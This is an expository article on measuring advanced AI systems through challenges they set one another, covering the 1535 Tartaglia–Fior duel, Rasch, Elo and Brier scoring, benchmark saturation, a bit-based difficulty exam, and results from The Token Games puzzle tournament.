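# Measuring AI systems beyond human ability by having them set problems for one another

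## Measuring ability by comparison: the basic ideas

Measurement by mutual challenge compares AI systems using tests that the systems write for one another. One language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes a question or puzzle, other models attempt it, and the roles rotate. A statistical formula then turns the record of successes and failures into a rating for each model. Researchers took up the method because the strongest models now answer nearly every question correctly on many tests written by people. Its parts are much older than AI and come from mathematics contests, psychology and chess.

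An ordinary exam gives an absolute score. Someone fixes the questions and answer key in advance, and a mark of 87 out of 100 means that the candidate got 87 questions right, regardless of how the other candidates did. A relative measurement works more like a league table, using results between participants to place each one relative to the others. It can in principle do without the examiner that an exam needs, who can write hard questions and knows the answers, but its numbers do not refer to any particular task. If every player in a chess club improved by the same amount overnight, the club's ratings would not change.

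### The duel of 1535

Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century tested one another in public contests. History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, taken from Toscano's book on the period, lists pupils, university chairs and salaries among the stakes. Early in 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of mathematics in Venice. Each man wrote thirty problems for the other and deposited them with a notary, Iacomo Zambelli. Each then had forty or fifty days to solve the other's problems, and owed a tavern dinner for every one he failed to solve. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems in about two hours, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

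Fior had been confident because he knew a secret method for solving one kind of cubic equation. Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer in Bologna, had discovered it, kept it to himself and passed it on his deathbed to Fior, his student, according to MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia*. In modern notation the equation is x³ + px = q, with p and q positive. All thirty of Fior's problems were of this type, though he disguised them, according to Katscher's *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*. MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* reproduces several. In one, a tree 12 braccia high breaks so that the height of the stump is the cube root of the length of the fallen part. In another, a merchant sells a sapphire for 500 ducats at a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. If x is the cube root, the tree problem becomes x³ + x = 12 and the sapphire problem becomes x³ + x = 500.

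Such problems are routine for anyone who knows the rule. Tartaglia's worked example, from a letter of 1539, was x³ + 3x = 10. The solver first finds two numbers whose difference is 10 and whose product is the cube of a third of 3, which is 1. These are √26 + 5 and √26 − 5. Subtracting the cube root of the smaller from the cube root of the larger gives the answer, about 1.699. A solver in 1535 who didn't know the rule had to rely on Luca Pacioli's standard treatise, in which Pacioli declared a general method impossible. Fior was counting on that. By Tartaglia's account, he found the rule himself only eight days before the date for collecting the sealed problems. He chose a variety of problems for his own list to show that he was versatile and did not depend on a few secret discoveries.

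Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) take this contest as the template for *MathDuels*, a system in which language models write mathematics problems for each other, and argue that the contest exposed a gap no static test could have revealed. The history supports perhaps half of that claim. The contest did reach past what ordinary examiners knew, since hardly anyone alive could have written Fior's list together with its answers, though anybody competent could check a proposed answer by substituting it into the equation. But what exposed Fior was a broad list of problems, which a good examiner could have set. Fior's own thirty problems all tested the same thing. A few weeks earlier Tartaglia would probably have scored zero on them, with much the same general ability as a mathematician, and that result would have shown little except that Fior had inherited a formula. An AI system that sets problems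 could likewise beat an abler opponent if it knows something its opponent doesn't.

The modern schemes keep the duel's two roles. A *proposer* writes a *challenge*, which is a question or puzzle, and a *solver* attempts a challenge that another participant wrote. (Papers also call the proposer an author, setter or questioner, and the solver an answerer.) Usually every model takes both roles in turn. Several solvers given the same challenge form a *panel*.

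*Adjudication* means deciding whether a challenge is valid and whether an answer to it is right. In Venice, contestants relied mostly on custom. Under a gentlemen's agreement, they were not supposed to set problems they could not solve themselves, and they debated disputes publicly in front of judges. Nobody enforced the agreement very strictly. A review of Toscano's book, *The secret formula*, leaves open whether Fior could solve his own thirty problems, since he kept begging Tartaglia for the method afterwards. Gerolamo Cardano, the Milanese physician who later published the solution of the cubic, tried a better safeguard in 1539. He sent Tartaglia two questions and gave the solutions separately to the messenger, who was to hand them over only if Tartaglia failed. Cardano wanted to avoid the suspicion that he was fishing for answers he did not have. The AI literature calls a solution like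 this a *committed answer*, meaning one that the proposer fixes before any solver responds. Commitment stops the proposer from changing the answer later, but the answer may still be wrong.

### From results to a scale

Counting solved problems shows who won a duel, but it isn't enough to tell how much abler one participant is than another, because we cannot observe ability directly. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied ability through the relationships between scores. At one boys' school he compared the pupils' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their pitch discrimination, the skill of telling two nearly identical tones apart. For each pair of measures he computed a correlation, a number that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. All the correlations were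 positive. Pitch discrimination correlated with classics at 0.66 and with mathematics at 0.45. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40).

Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, in different amounts, on one common function, which psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. If something like it exists among AI systems, a rating from one set of challenges should carry over to others, and the proposers' choice of topics matters less. *A Gaggle of g's* recounts how Godfrey Thomson, one of the early opponents of Spearman's inference, spent much of his career arguing that many overlapping factors can produce the same pattern of correlations without a single common factor. On Thomson's view, a single number can still be a useful summary of a participant, but it need not measure any one thing.

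Correlations of this kind describe differences within a group. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, pointed out that under his own model, high correlations between test questions arise from the wide spread of ability among the people tested. The correlations would shrink among people of nearly equal ability. A tournament that includes some very weak models will therefore tend to show a clearer general factor than one with only the leading models.

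*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone, showed how to turn comparisons into distances on a scale. Suppose judges look at two specimens of handwriting and say which is better. The closer the specimens are in quality, the more evenly the verdicts split, so the split can be used to estimate the distance between them. Thurstone supposed that the excellence a judge perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. In his simplest case, every specimen's curve has the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of the scale. A 50–50 split puts two specimens level. If 84% of the verdicts favour specimen A over specimen B, A's average lead is one standard deviation of the difference between them, because about 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its middle. Since the perceived excellence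 of both specimens varies, that standard deviation is √2 units, which puts A about 1.41 units above B.

Every rating of AI systems shares two features with Thurstone's scale. The zero point is arbitrary, because the calculation uses only differences between specimens. The size of a difference can also be estimated only when the verdicts sometimes disagree. If every verdict favours A over B, any sufficiently large distance between them fits the data equally well. Tartaglia's thirty-to-nothing win therefore ranks the two men but sets no upper limit on the gap between them.

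Thurstone's comparisons set like against like. In a test, a person meets a question. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch treated that meeting as a contest too, and gave each side one number, an ability for the person and a difficulty for the question:

Pr(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference between a solver's ability and a problem's difficulty into the probability that the solver succeeds. When ability equals difficulty, that probability is one half. Columbia Public Health's *Rasch Modeling* likewise defines a question's difficulty as the ability at which people get it right half the time. If a solver has ability 1.8 and a problem has difficulty 0.7, the difference is 1.1 and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the solver succeeds three times in four.

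A weaker solver, of ability 0.7, has even odds (1 to 1) on that problem, while the stronger solver's odds are 3 to 1. On a harder problem, of difficulty 1.8, the stronger solver's odds fall to 1 to 1 and the weaker one's to 1 to 3. The stronger solver's odds are three times as good in both cases. Rasch built his theory on this property. If his model holds, the comparison between two people does not depend on which questions they received, and the comparison between two questions does not depend on who attempted them. This is very useful for mutual challenge, because no AI model attempts its own problems and so no two models face quite the same test.

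The condition "if the model holds" matters, though, because Rasch assumed that, given a person's ability, their answer to one question is independent of their answers to the others. Fior's list violates that assumption almost completely. A solver who had the rule would solve all thirty problems and a solver without it would solve almost none, so the thirty results carried roughly the information of one. Applying the Rasch formula anyway would count them as thirty separate pieces of evidence.

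An *Elo rating*, familiar from chess, is a number for a player's relative strength, chosen so that the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, a tournament in which language models set each other programming puzzles, use the standard version:

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. The curve relating lead to win rate is the Rasch curve in different units, with a second player in place of the problem. The difference of 1.1 in the example above is about 191 Elo points. As with Thurstone's specimens, only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Henniger and Poesia set one model at 1000 for convenience and rate the rest relative to it, so a 1300 in their tournament cannot be compared with a 1300 in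 chess or in a tournament with other participants. Fitting ratings to a whole table of results is a separate problem with its own difficulties.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Some schemes ask the solver for a probability, such as "70% that the statement is true", instead of an answer that is either right or wrong. A solver's *calibration* is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated solver gives 70% to each of a hundred statements, about seventy of them will be true.

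The usual penalty is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A solver who gives a true statement a probability of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Giving a false statement 0.9 scores 0.81, and giving it 0.99 scores 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. A solver who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, which is a useful benchmark because a solver with a higher average would have done better by answering 0.5 to every question.

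The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a solver privately believes that a statement has probability *q* and reports *p*. The penalty it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q. So the solver minimizes the penalty it expects by reporting what it believes. If its belief is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*.

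Calibration alone doesn't show that a solver knows anything about the statements it judges. If half the statements in a set are true, a solver that gives each one a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help distinguish the true statements from the false ones. The Brier score accounts for this because the term q(1 − q) gets smaller only as a solver's justified beliefs move away from one half. A good score therefore requires both knowledge and an accurate sense of its limits.

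### The steps every scheme shares

Mutual challenge has five steps, though designers arrange them differently. A proposer writes a challenge and normally commits to an answer. A person or an automated system checks the challenge. The solvers answer it. A scoring rule assigns points or penalties to the solvers and often also to the proposer. After many rounds, a statistical model converts the results into ratings.

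The checking step varies most. In *The Token Games*, a program first runs the proposer's own solution, and if it fails, the opponent wins the point without attempting the puzzle. In *MathDuels*, the solvers go first, and another language model examines a problem only if at least one solver's answer differs from the proposer's. Scoring differs as well. A correct answer in *The Token Games* earns the solver only a draw for that round, while in *MathDuels* it counts directly towards the solver's ability. *The Token Games* computes a single rating from who won each match, whereas *MathDuels* rates every model both as a solver and by the difficulty of the problems it wrote, then averages the two ratings.

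## Why fixed tests stop separating the strongest systems

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This happens well before any system reaches 100%. The Rasch formula shows how quickly a test loses its power to separate systems as their scores approach 100%.

### How much one answer reveals

Statisticians use a quantity called Fisher information for how much a result reveals about the ability behind it. It depends on how steeply the chance of success rises with ability and on how much luck scatters the result. Write p for a solver's chance of getting a question right. Under the Rasch formula the slope is p(1 − p), and the variance of a result that can only be 1 or 0 is also p(1 − p). Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

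information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

A question provides the most information about a solver's ability when the solver has an even chance of answering it correctly. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. It therefore takes about 25 questions at 99% to provide as much information as one at even odds. Information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability, measured in *logits*, is 1 divided by the square root of the total. One extra logit multiplies a solver's odds by about 2.7 and corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

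| Chance of success on each question | Information per question | Standard error with 100 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.2 logits | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 logits | about 280 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.0 logits | about 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 3.2 logits | about 25,000 |

Suppose system A gets 99% of questions of some kind right and system B gets 98%. A's odds are 99 to 1 and B's are 49 to 1, so A leads by 0.7 logits, or about 120 Elo points, which is a respectable lead. On a 100-question test, that lead amounts to one question on average, and the standard error of the difference is 1.2 logits, too large to show which system is ahead. On 100 harder questions, which the same two systems get right 59% and 41% of the time, the same lead amounts to about 17 questions and the standard error is below 0.3 logits.

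Mistakes in the answer key make the strongest systems even harder to separate. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a solver that is right 99% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer as the key will score about 94%. Most of its lost marks will come from errors in the key. With 100 questions, the standard error of its estimated ability rises from 1.0 to about 2.5 logits.

The formula is symmetric, so a question that nearly every system fails is as uninformative as one that nearly every system answers correctly. A test that is much too hard will therefore separate systems poorly until they improve.

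### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, has moved along most of this curve in under two years. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium built it because models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). One of its questions asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

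Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, when the best model scored about 8%. The score was low partly by design, because the makers rejected questions that existing models could answer (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*). By February 2026 the top score was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026, scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

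If all the questions were equally hard for a given system, the information per question would have been 0.07 at the first score, 0.25 at the second and 0.19 at the third. These figures are upper limits because real questions differ in difficulty. For example, a system certain to get a particular 74% of the questions right and the other 26% wrong would yield no information. Still, contrary to what the headlines suggested, the exam was rather poor at comparing the models of early 2025 and became good at it just as people began to worry that it was becoming too easy.

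Humanity's Last Exam has not saturated yet. With 2,500 questions, chance shifts a score by less than one percentage point either way. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 74.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 67.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. How the tester runs the model affects the score more than chance does. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives Opus 5.5 only 61.4% on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page.

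But the exam is running out of room to measure further gains. If its questions are equally difficult, the rise from 8% to 74% is a gain of about 3.5 logits in 22 months. Another gain of that size would take the top score to 99%, if the answer key is accurate enough to allow it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the exam as a legacy evaluation, and the firm's main index uses a successor, HLE-Diamond.

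Scores on other tests have risen faster. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to require reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026, and by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on it, though only with a special test setup. A perfect score is the extreme case of what the table above shows and, like Tartaglia's thirty out of thirty, sets no upper limit on the ability of whoever achieved it.

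Stricter marking can widen the gaps between the leading models' scores again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The stricter score is useful to anyone who has to rely on a model, but it does less to solve saturation than the wider range suggests. If errors were independent, a model that is right 96% of the time would get four answers in a row right 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time would do so 92% of the time. Much of the wider spread therefore comes from multiplying probabilities. Marking four answers as a single pass or fail can't provide more information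 about ability than marking each answer separately.

### Questions that are both hard and checkable

Testers can replace a saturated test with a harder one as long as someone can write it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern in mathematics. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems released in 2021. AIME 2025, an American competition for strong school pupils, was saturated on release, with Grok-3 scoring 93.3%. FrontierMath, whose problems can each take an expert days, came out in November 2024, and thirteen months later GPT-5.2 Pro was solving 40.7% of its main tiers. Each new test required more specialized writers and more effort to check.

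Marro and colleagues call the end point of this trend the *post-comprehension regime*, in which the usual ways of testing can no longer measure any significant improvement in the leading models. One or more of four conditions then hold:

1. People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier.
2. There is no answer key, because people cannot verify a reference answer even when a model proposes one.
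3. People cannot evaluate an answer as a whole.
4. Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a truly hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

FrontierMath shows how near some of these conditions are. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a month later the research group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. For a year and a half, nobody knew that the answer key was badly wrong, and the reviewers needed AI's help to find out. But people did the final review, and they could evidently recognize an error once it was pointed out to them. Marro and colleagues base their alternative to an answer key on this difference between finding an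 error and recognizing one.

Skilled examiners with enough time and money can still find a great deal that models do badly, so their stronger claim, that people can no longer reliably produce verified, challenging questions, goes too far. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) released a test in November 2026 that covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading, materials science and several other fields, and the best model scored 12%. A low score doesn't prove that a test is good, because broken or impossible questions also lower scores, as FrontierMath's broken problems did.

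Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* that, once systems exceed human ability, examiners may not know which tasks are both hard and verifiable, and that the bottleneck is the examiner's ability to write questions that separate strong systems. They consider this difficulty "inherent to absolute-scale evaluation" and propose that models write the challenges instead, with a reward for separating other models from each other.

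The claim is convincing for scales that measure AI systems by comparison with people. The forum post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* builds such a scale from mathematics competitions by estimating how rare a person with the same result would be and converting that rarity to an IQ. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad corresponds to an IQ of 171, and a perfect score, which about one American in eight million achieves, corresponds to 177. In July 2026 two AI systems got perfect scores under official grading. The scale ends there because there are no rarer people to compare them with.

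It is less clear that every absolute scale must fail in the same way. To be useful above human level, a scale needs tasks that are hard enough, a way to check the answers, and a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how well people or existing systems do. None of these requires an examiner who could solve the tasks.

### Longer tasks and unsolved problems

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes most reasoning tests to date as text only, easy to grade, short enough for an expert to finish in several hours, and within the ability of human experts. The essay declares this combination obsolete and recommends dropping one of these features at a time.

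Longer tasks can separate strong systems because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose one system gets each step right 99.9% of the time, another does so 99.95% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. A test of individual steps would need an enormous number of questions to tell them apart. On tasks of 700 steps, the first succeeds about 50% of the time and the second about 70%. The longer task brings the success rate, p, back to the middle of its range, where each result carries the most information. This calculation leaves out a system's ability to notice and repair its own mistakes, which long tasks also test. Epoch AI suggests using long runs of strategic card games such as Magic: The Gathering, and very large software projects, such as a C compiler as good as those programmers commonly use.

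Long tasks are expensive to write, run and grade, so a test will contain few of them. With only ten tasks, each of which a system has an even chance of solving, the standard error of its estimated ability is 0.63 logits. Long tasks also don't stay hard forever. According to the same essay, some precisely specified software tasks that would take people weeks already seem to be within reach of AI. Longer tasks therefore keep the absolute test useful for longer, perhaps much longer, but someone still has to specify what counts as success and be able to check it.

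Optimization problems avoid the second of those demands. To test how much a system can speed up a numerical program, the tester runs the old and new versions and compares the times. This requires no answer key, and it can still measure improvement after a system passes the best human result. But there is presumably a fastest possible program, and when improvement stops, nobody can tell whether the system has reached that limit or the limit of its own ability.

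The most direct challenge to Han and colleagues comes from mathematics, where people can pose questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI has collected problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can check a proposed solution. Programs called proof checkers extend this idea to theorems by verifying every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, regardless of its length or author. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's model has already formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 30 hours. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

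Formal proof does well against the four conditions of the post-comprehension regime. Mathematicians have many unanswered questions, and the checker needs no answer key and examines the whole answer. Marro and colleagues object that formal verification only reduces the problem, because people must still understand what the tool does and confirm that its input is well specified. A checker establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. This seems manageable for a famous conjecture with a short statement, but it gets harder when the statement rests on pages of new definitions.

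Unsolved problems fall short as a measuring instrument because their difficulty is unknown. Hernández-Orallo (2026) points out in *Artificiality's First Exam* that even where verification is clear, as in theorem proving, the scale of difficulty remains unknown until somebody finds a solution. Decades of failure by mathematicians indicate that a problem is hard for them using the methods they tried, but it may be easy for a machine. Each problem also works only once, since later systems may have read the published solution. A system's failure reveals very little, because the problem may be slightly beyond it, far beyond it, or impossible as posed. A list of solved problems proves that a system can do remarkable things, but it doesn't provide a unit for measuring how much better the system is than last year's.

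We can learn more from such a problem by giving it to several systems before any of them has seen a solution. If one succeeds and the others fail, the result favours that system however hard the problem was, because in the Rasch model difficulty cancels out of a comparison between solvers. But this measures the systems only relative to one another, so Han and colleagues are right on this point.

### Measuring difficulty in bits

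Hernández-Orallo addresses the missing part with an exam whose difficulty scale comes from the theory of computation. The test taker sees the beginning of a sequence and must get all of the next five terms right. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. These are the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols in order (H, He, Li, Be and so on), so the next five terms are M, A, S, P, S. The examiner generates each sequence from a rule, so the answer is known however hard the rule is to discover.

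The measure of difficulty goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Imagine a solver who looks for the rule by trying every possible program, giving short programs more running time than long ones. If the right program is ℓ bits long and runs for τ steps, this search finds it within about 2^ℓ × τ steps. Levin's complexity, written Kt, is the logarithm of that number:

Kt = ℓ + log₂ τ.

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 30 bits. Each additional bit doubles the search. The scale has a true zero and a fixed unit, and the examiner can place a question on it before anyone attempts the question.

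Earlier tests of this kind used programs for very simple abstract machines, which know nothing about chemical elements. Hernández-Orallo uses a language model as the machine and hints in plain English as the programs. The cost of a hint is the negative logarithm, in base 2, of the probability that the model assigns to its words after reading the visible part of the sequence. A hint that the model considers a one-in-a-million continuation costs about 20 bits, while an obvious one costs almost nothing. The running time is the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the model processes before it answers. The difficulty of a question is then the lowest total over all hints that lead the model to the right continuation:

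Kt = min over hints of [cost of the hint + log₂(number of tokens)].

A weak examiner can set questions for a strong candidate because the reference model, which assigns the costs, only has to follow the rule behind a question when given a hint. It doesn't have to discover the rule, and a small model can follow many rules that it would never have found.

A sequence can also seem hard because it is ambiguous. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if the rule is "the nth letter n times", and d if it is "one a, then every other letter twice". Hernández-Orallo shows more terms until no rival rule of similar complexity fits them and continues differently, and only then admits the question. This meets the fourth condition of Marro and colleagues fairly well, though it excludes only the rivals that the search finds.

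Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, invented the rules and looked for rivals and for shorter hints. Of the 151 sequences, 107 came out the same when their rules were rerun. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the main reference, 71 of these had no plausible rivals, and the model could continue 51 with hints. Twelve models then took the exam, with three attempts at each question. They ranged from the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-2-7B, through GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several cheap Gemini models, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

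Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success curve passes 50%. This is roughly 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, and roughly 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's curve drops below one success in three at 190 bits, while the hardest question is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between 190 and 380 bits a "supra-intelligence window". In this range, a small model has certified questions that the best candidate mostly fails and that stronger systems might one day answer.

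That is a counterexample to the claim that the problem is inherent to absolute scales. The questions are hard, the answers are checkable, and the scale does not depend on who takes the test. However, every difficulty rating is an upper estimate, because it is impossible to be certain of finding the hint that takes the fewest bits. A question rated at 380 bits may have a hint that takes far fewer, which the search missed. The ratings also depend on the reference model. With Phi-4 in place of Qwen3-14B, the window for GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks to between 178 and 187 bits, and with the smaller Qwen3-8B it disappears.

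The fitted curves are also hard to reconcile with the theory. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls from two thirds to one third over 61 bits of difficulty, an increase that would make Levin's search about two billion billion times longer. A solver that searched this way on a fixed budget would go from success to failure within a few bits. So either the estimated difficulties are off by tens of bits, or strong models find rules in a way the theory doesn't describe, and quite possibly both. Much simpler quantities predict success nearly as well. The number of bits needed to encode the hint, leaving out the running time, correlates with success at −0.78. The number needed to encode the visible terms alone, which can be calculated without knowing the rule, correlates at −0.68.

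It is less clear whether bits on this exam measure general ability. The abilities correlate at 0.76 with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, but only ten of the models appear in both, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.9. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored level with Claude Fable 5.1, possibly in part because Gemini wrote the questions or because Fable often refused to answer, which sent questions to a fallback model. All the questions are sequences in English that draw mostly on Western culture. Hernández-Orallo has shown that, for one narrow kind of task, an absolute scale can extend beyond the systems it measures, and suggests trying small games next. Nobody has yet built such a scale for open-ended work, where no one can generate the answer first and derive the question from it.

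## Challenges that a program can check

If a proposer writes its challenge as code, a computer can check the answer. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia have the solver look for an input that makes a function return True. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) have the solver predict what a program will print. Only the first scheme requires the proposer to know the answer to its own challenge, and most of the differences between the two schemes follow from this.

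### One round of The Token Games

*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the format. A puzzle is a Python function that takes a candidate answer and returns True if the answer is correct. Because the function checks the answer, nobody needs an answer key, and a puzzle may have several solutions or none. At least one puzzle in the original collection has no solution if a certain mathematical conjecture is true, in which case nobody can score 100%.

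*The Token Games* excludes impossible puzzles by making the proposer supply an input that works. A round has four steps:

1. The proposer receives the rules and a record of the duel so far, including the earlier puzzles and their outcomes. It reasons in private, writes a function that should be as hard as possible to satisfy, and adds a sample solution.
2. A program runs the function on the sample solution. If the function returns False, crashes or takes too long, the opponent gets a point and the round is over.
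3. Otherwise the opponent receives the code, without the explanation or the sample solution, and replies with an input of its own.
4. The program runs the function on that input. If it returns True, the round is a draw. If not, the proposer gets a point. The two models then swap roles.

In one duel DeepSeek V3.2 set Claude Haiku 4.5 a puzzle that comes down to a single line:

return pow(x, 5, 1022117) == 754241

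The function raises x to the fifth power, divides by 1,022,117 and checks whether the remainder is 754,241. To write such a puzzle, the proposer needs only to pick x, work out the remainder and put it in the code. DeepSeek gave 123,456 as its sample solution, but that number leaves a remainder of 995,348, so Haiku won the point without seeing the puzzle. DeepSeek had presumably made a mistake in the arithmetic, which it had to do without running any code.

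A solver can start by factoring 1,022,117 into the primes 1009 and 1013. By a standard theorem, raising a remainder to the power 816,077 then undoes raising it to the power 5, because 5 × 816,077 is one more than a multiple of 1008 × 1012. Doing this to 754,241 gives x = 394,033, and running the function confirms the answer. The puzzle is a small version of the RSA cipher, which in practice uses numbers too long to factor.

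The program tests each answer against the puzzle as written, so it can accept an answer the proposer did not intend. DeepSeek set another puzzle of this family with 233,341,700,023 as the intended answer, and GPT-5.5 replied with 1, which also worked. Grok 4.20 set a puzzle that required a number equal to zero whose reciprocal is negative. "Negative zero" qualifies under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, but Python stops with an error on any division by zero, so no input could succeed and Grok lost the point. Claude Opus 4.8 once lost a round because it put formatting marks around the intended answer.

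### What happened in 918 duels

The current version of the tournament has 16 models, two of which also compete at a low reasoning setting, for a total of 18 entrants. Henniger and Poesia had every entrant play every other six times, going first in half of the duels. That makes 918 duels of 14 rounds each, or 12,852 puzzles. The tournament cost $2,348, about $2.56 per duel. GPT-5.4 accounted for $401 and Grok 4 Fast for less than $2.

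Proposers failed their own puzzles in 28.2% of rounds and stumped their opponents in 16.3%. The remaining 55.6% were draws. Nearly two thirds of all points therefore came from proposers failing their own puzzles, so a model's rating depends heavily on whether it can judge what it is able to do. A model that set only trivial puzzles and solved everything it received could never lose a duel.

| Proposer | Failed its own puzzle | Valid puzzles that stumped the opponent | Rounds won as proposer |
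|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2% | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5% | 37.7% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.5, low setting | 66.4% | 28.3% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 95.0% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A model can have a low failure rate on its own puzzles because it is skilled or because it cautiously sets easy ones. Haiku 4.5 hardly ever failed its own puzzles, but its opponents hardly ever failed them either. GPT-5.4 failed only about twice as often as Haiku 4.5, while setting puzzles that stumped most of its opponents. The failure rate also depends on how much a model works through its puzzle. Of the two GPT-5.5 rows, the one for the low setting shows a failure rate about seven times as high. In an earlier version of the tournament, with ten models,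 the overall failure rate was 39.8%, and GPT-5.2 at its default setting failed 88 of its 90 puzzles.

Some models also competed poorly as proposers. In that earlier version, GPT-5 mini often left helpful comments in its code and sometimes included the expected answer. Henniger and Poesia found no model that used comments or variable names to mislead an opponent, although the rules allowed it.

They argue that duels cannot saturate, since a stronger newcomer can always set harder puzzles. That holds for the proposer's half of the game, but GPT-5.4 is already near the ceiling as a solver. It solved 450 of the 455 valid puzzles it received (98.9%), so further successes would reveal almost nothing about its ability. To measure its solving more closely, the tournament would need an opponent that sets harder puzzles than the current ones.

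It is also somewhat unclear why the hardest puzzles are hard. When Henniger and Poesia later gave every model its own valid puzzles again, without its notes, the models solved 90% of them. GPT-5.4, the most successful proposer, solved only 83% of its own. For 15% of its puzzles, neither GPT-5.4 nor its opponent in the duel found an answer from the code alone. When writing a puzzle, GPT-5.4 could start from the answer and build the puzzle around it, an advantage its opponents did not have.

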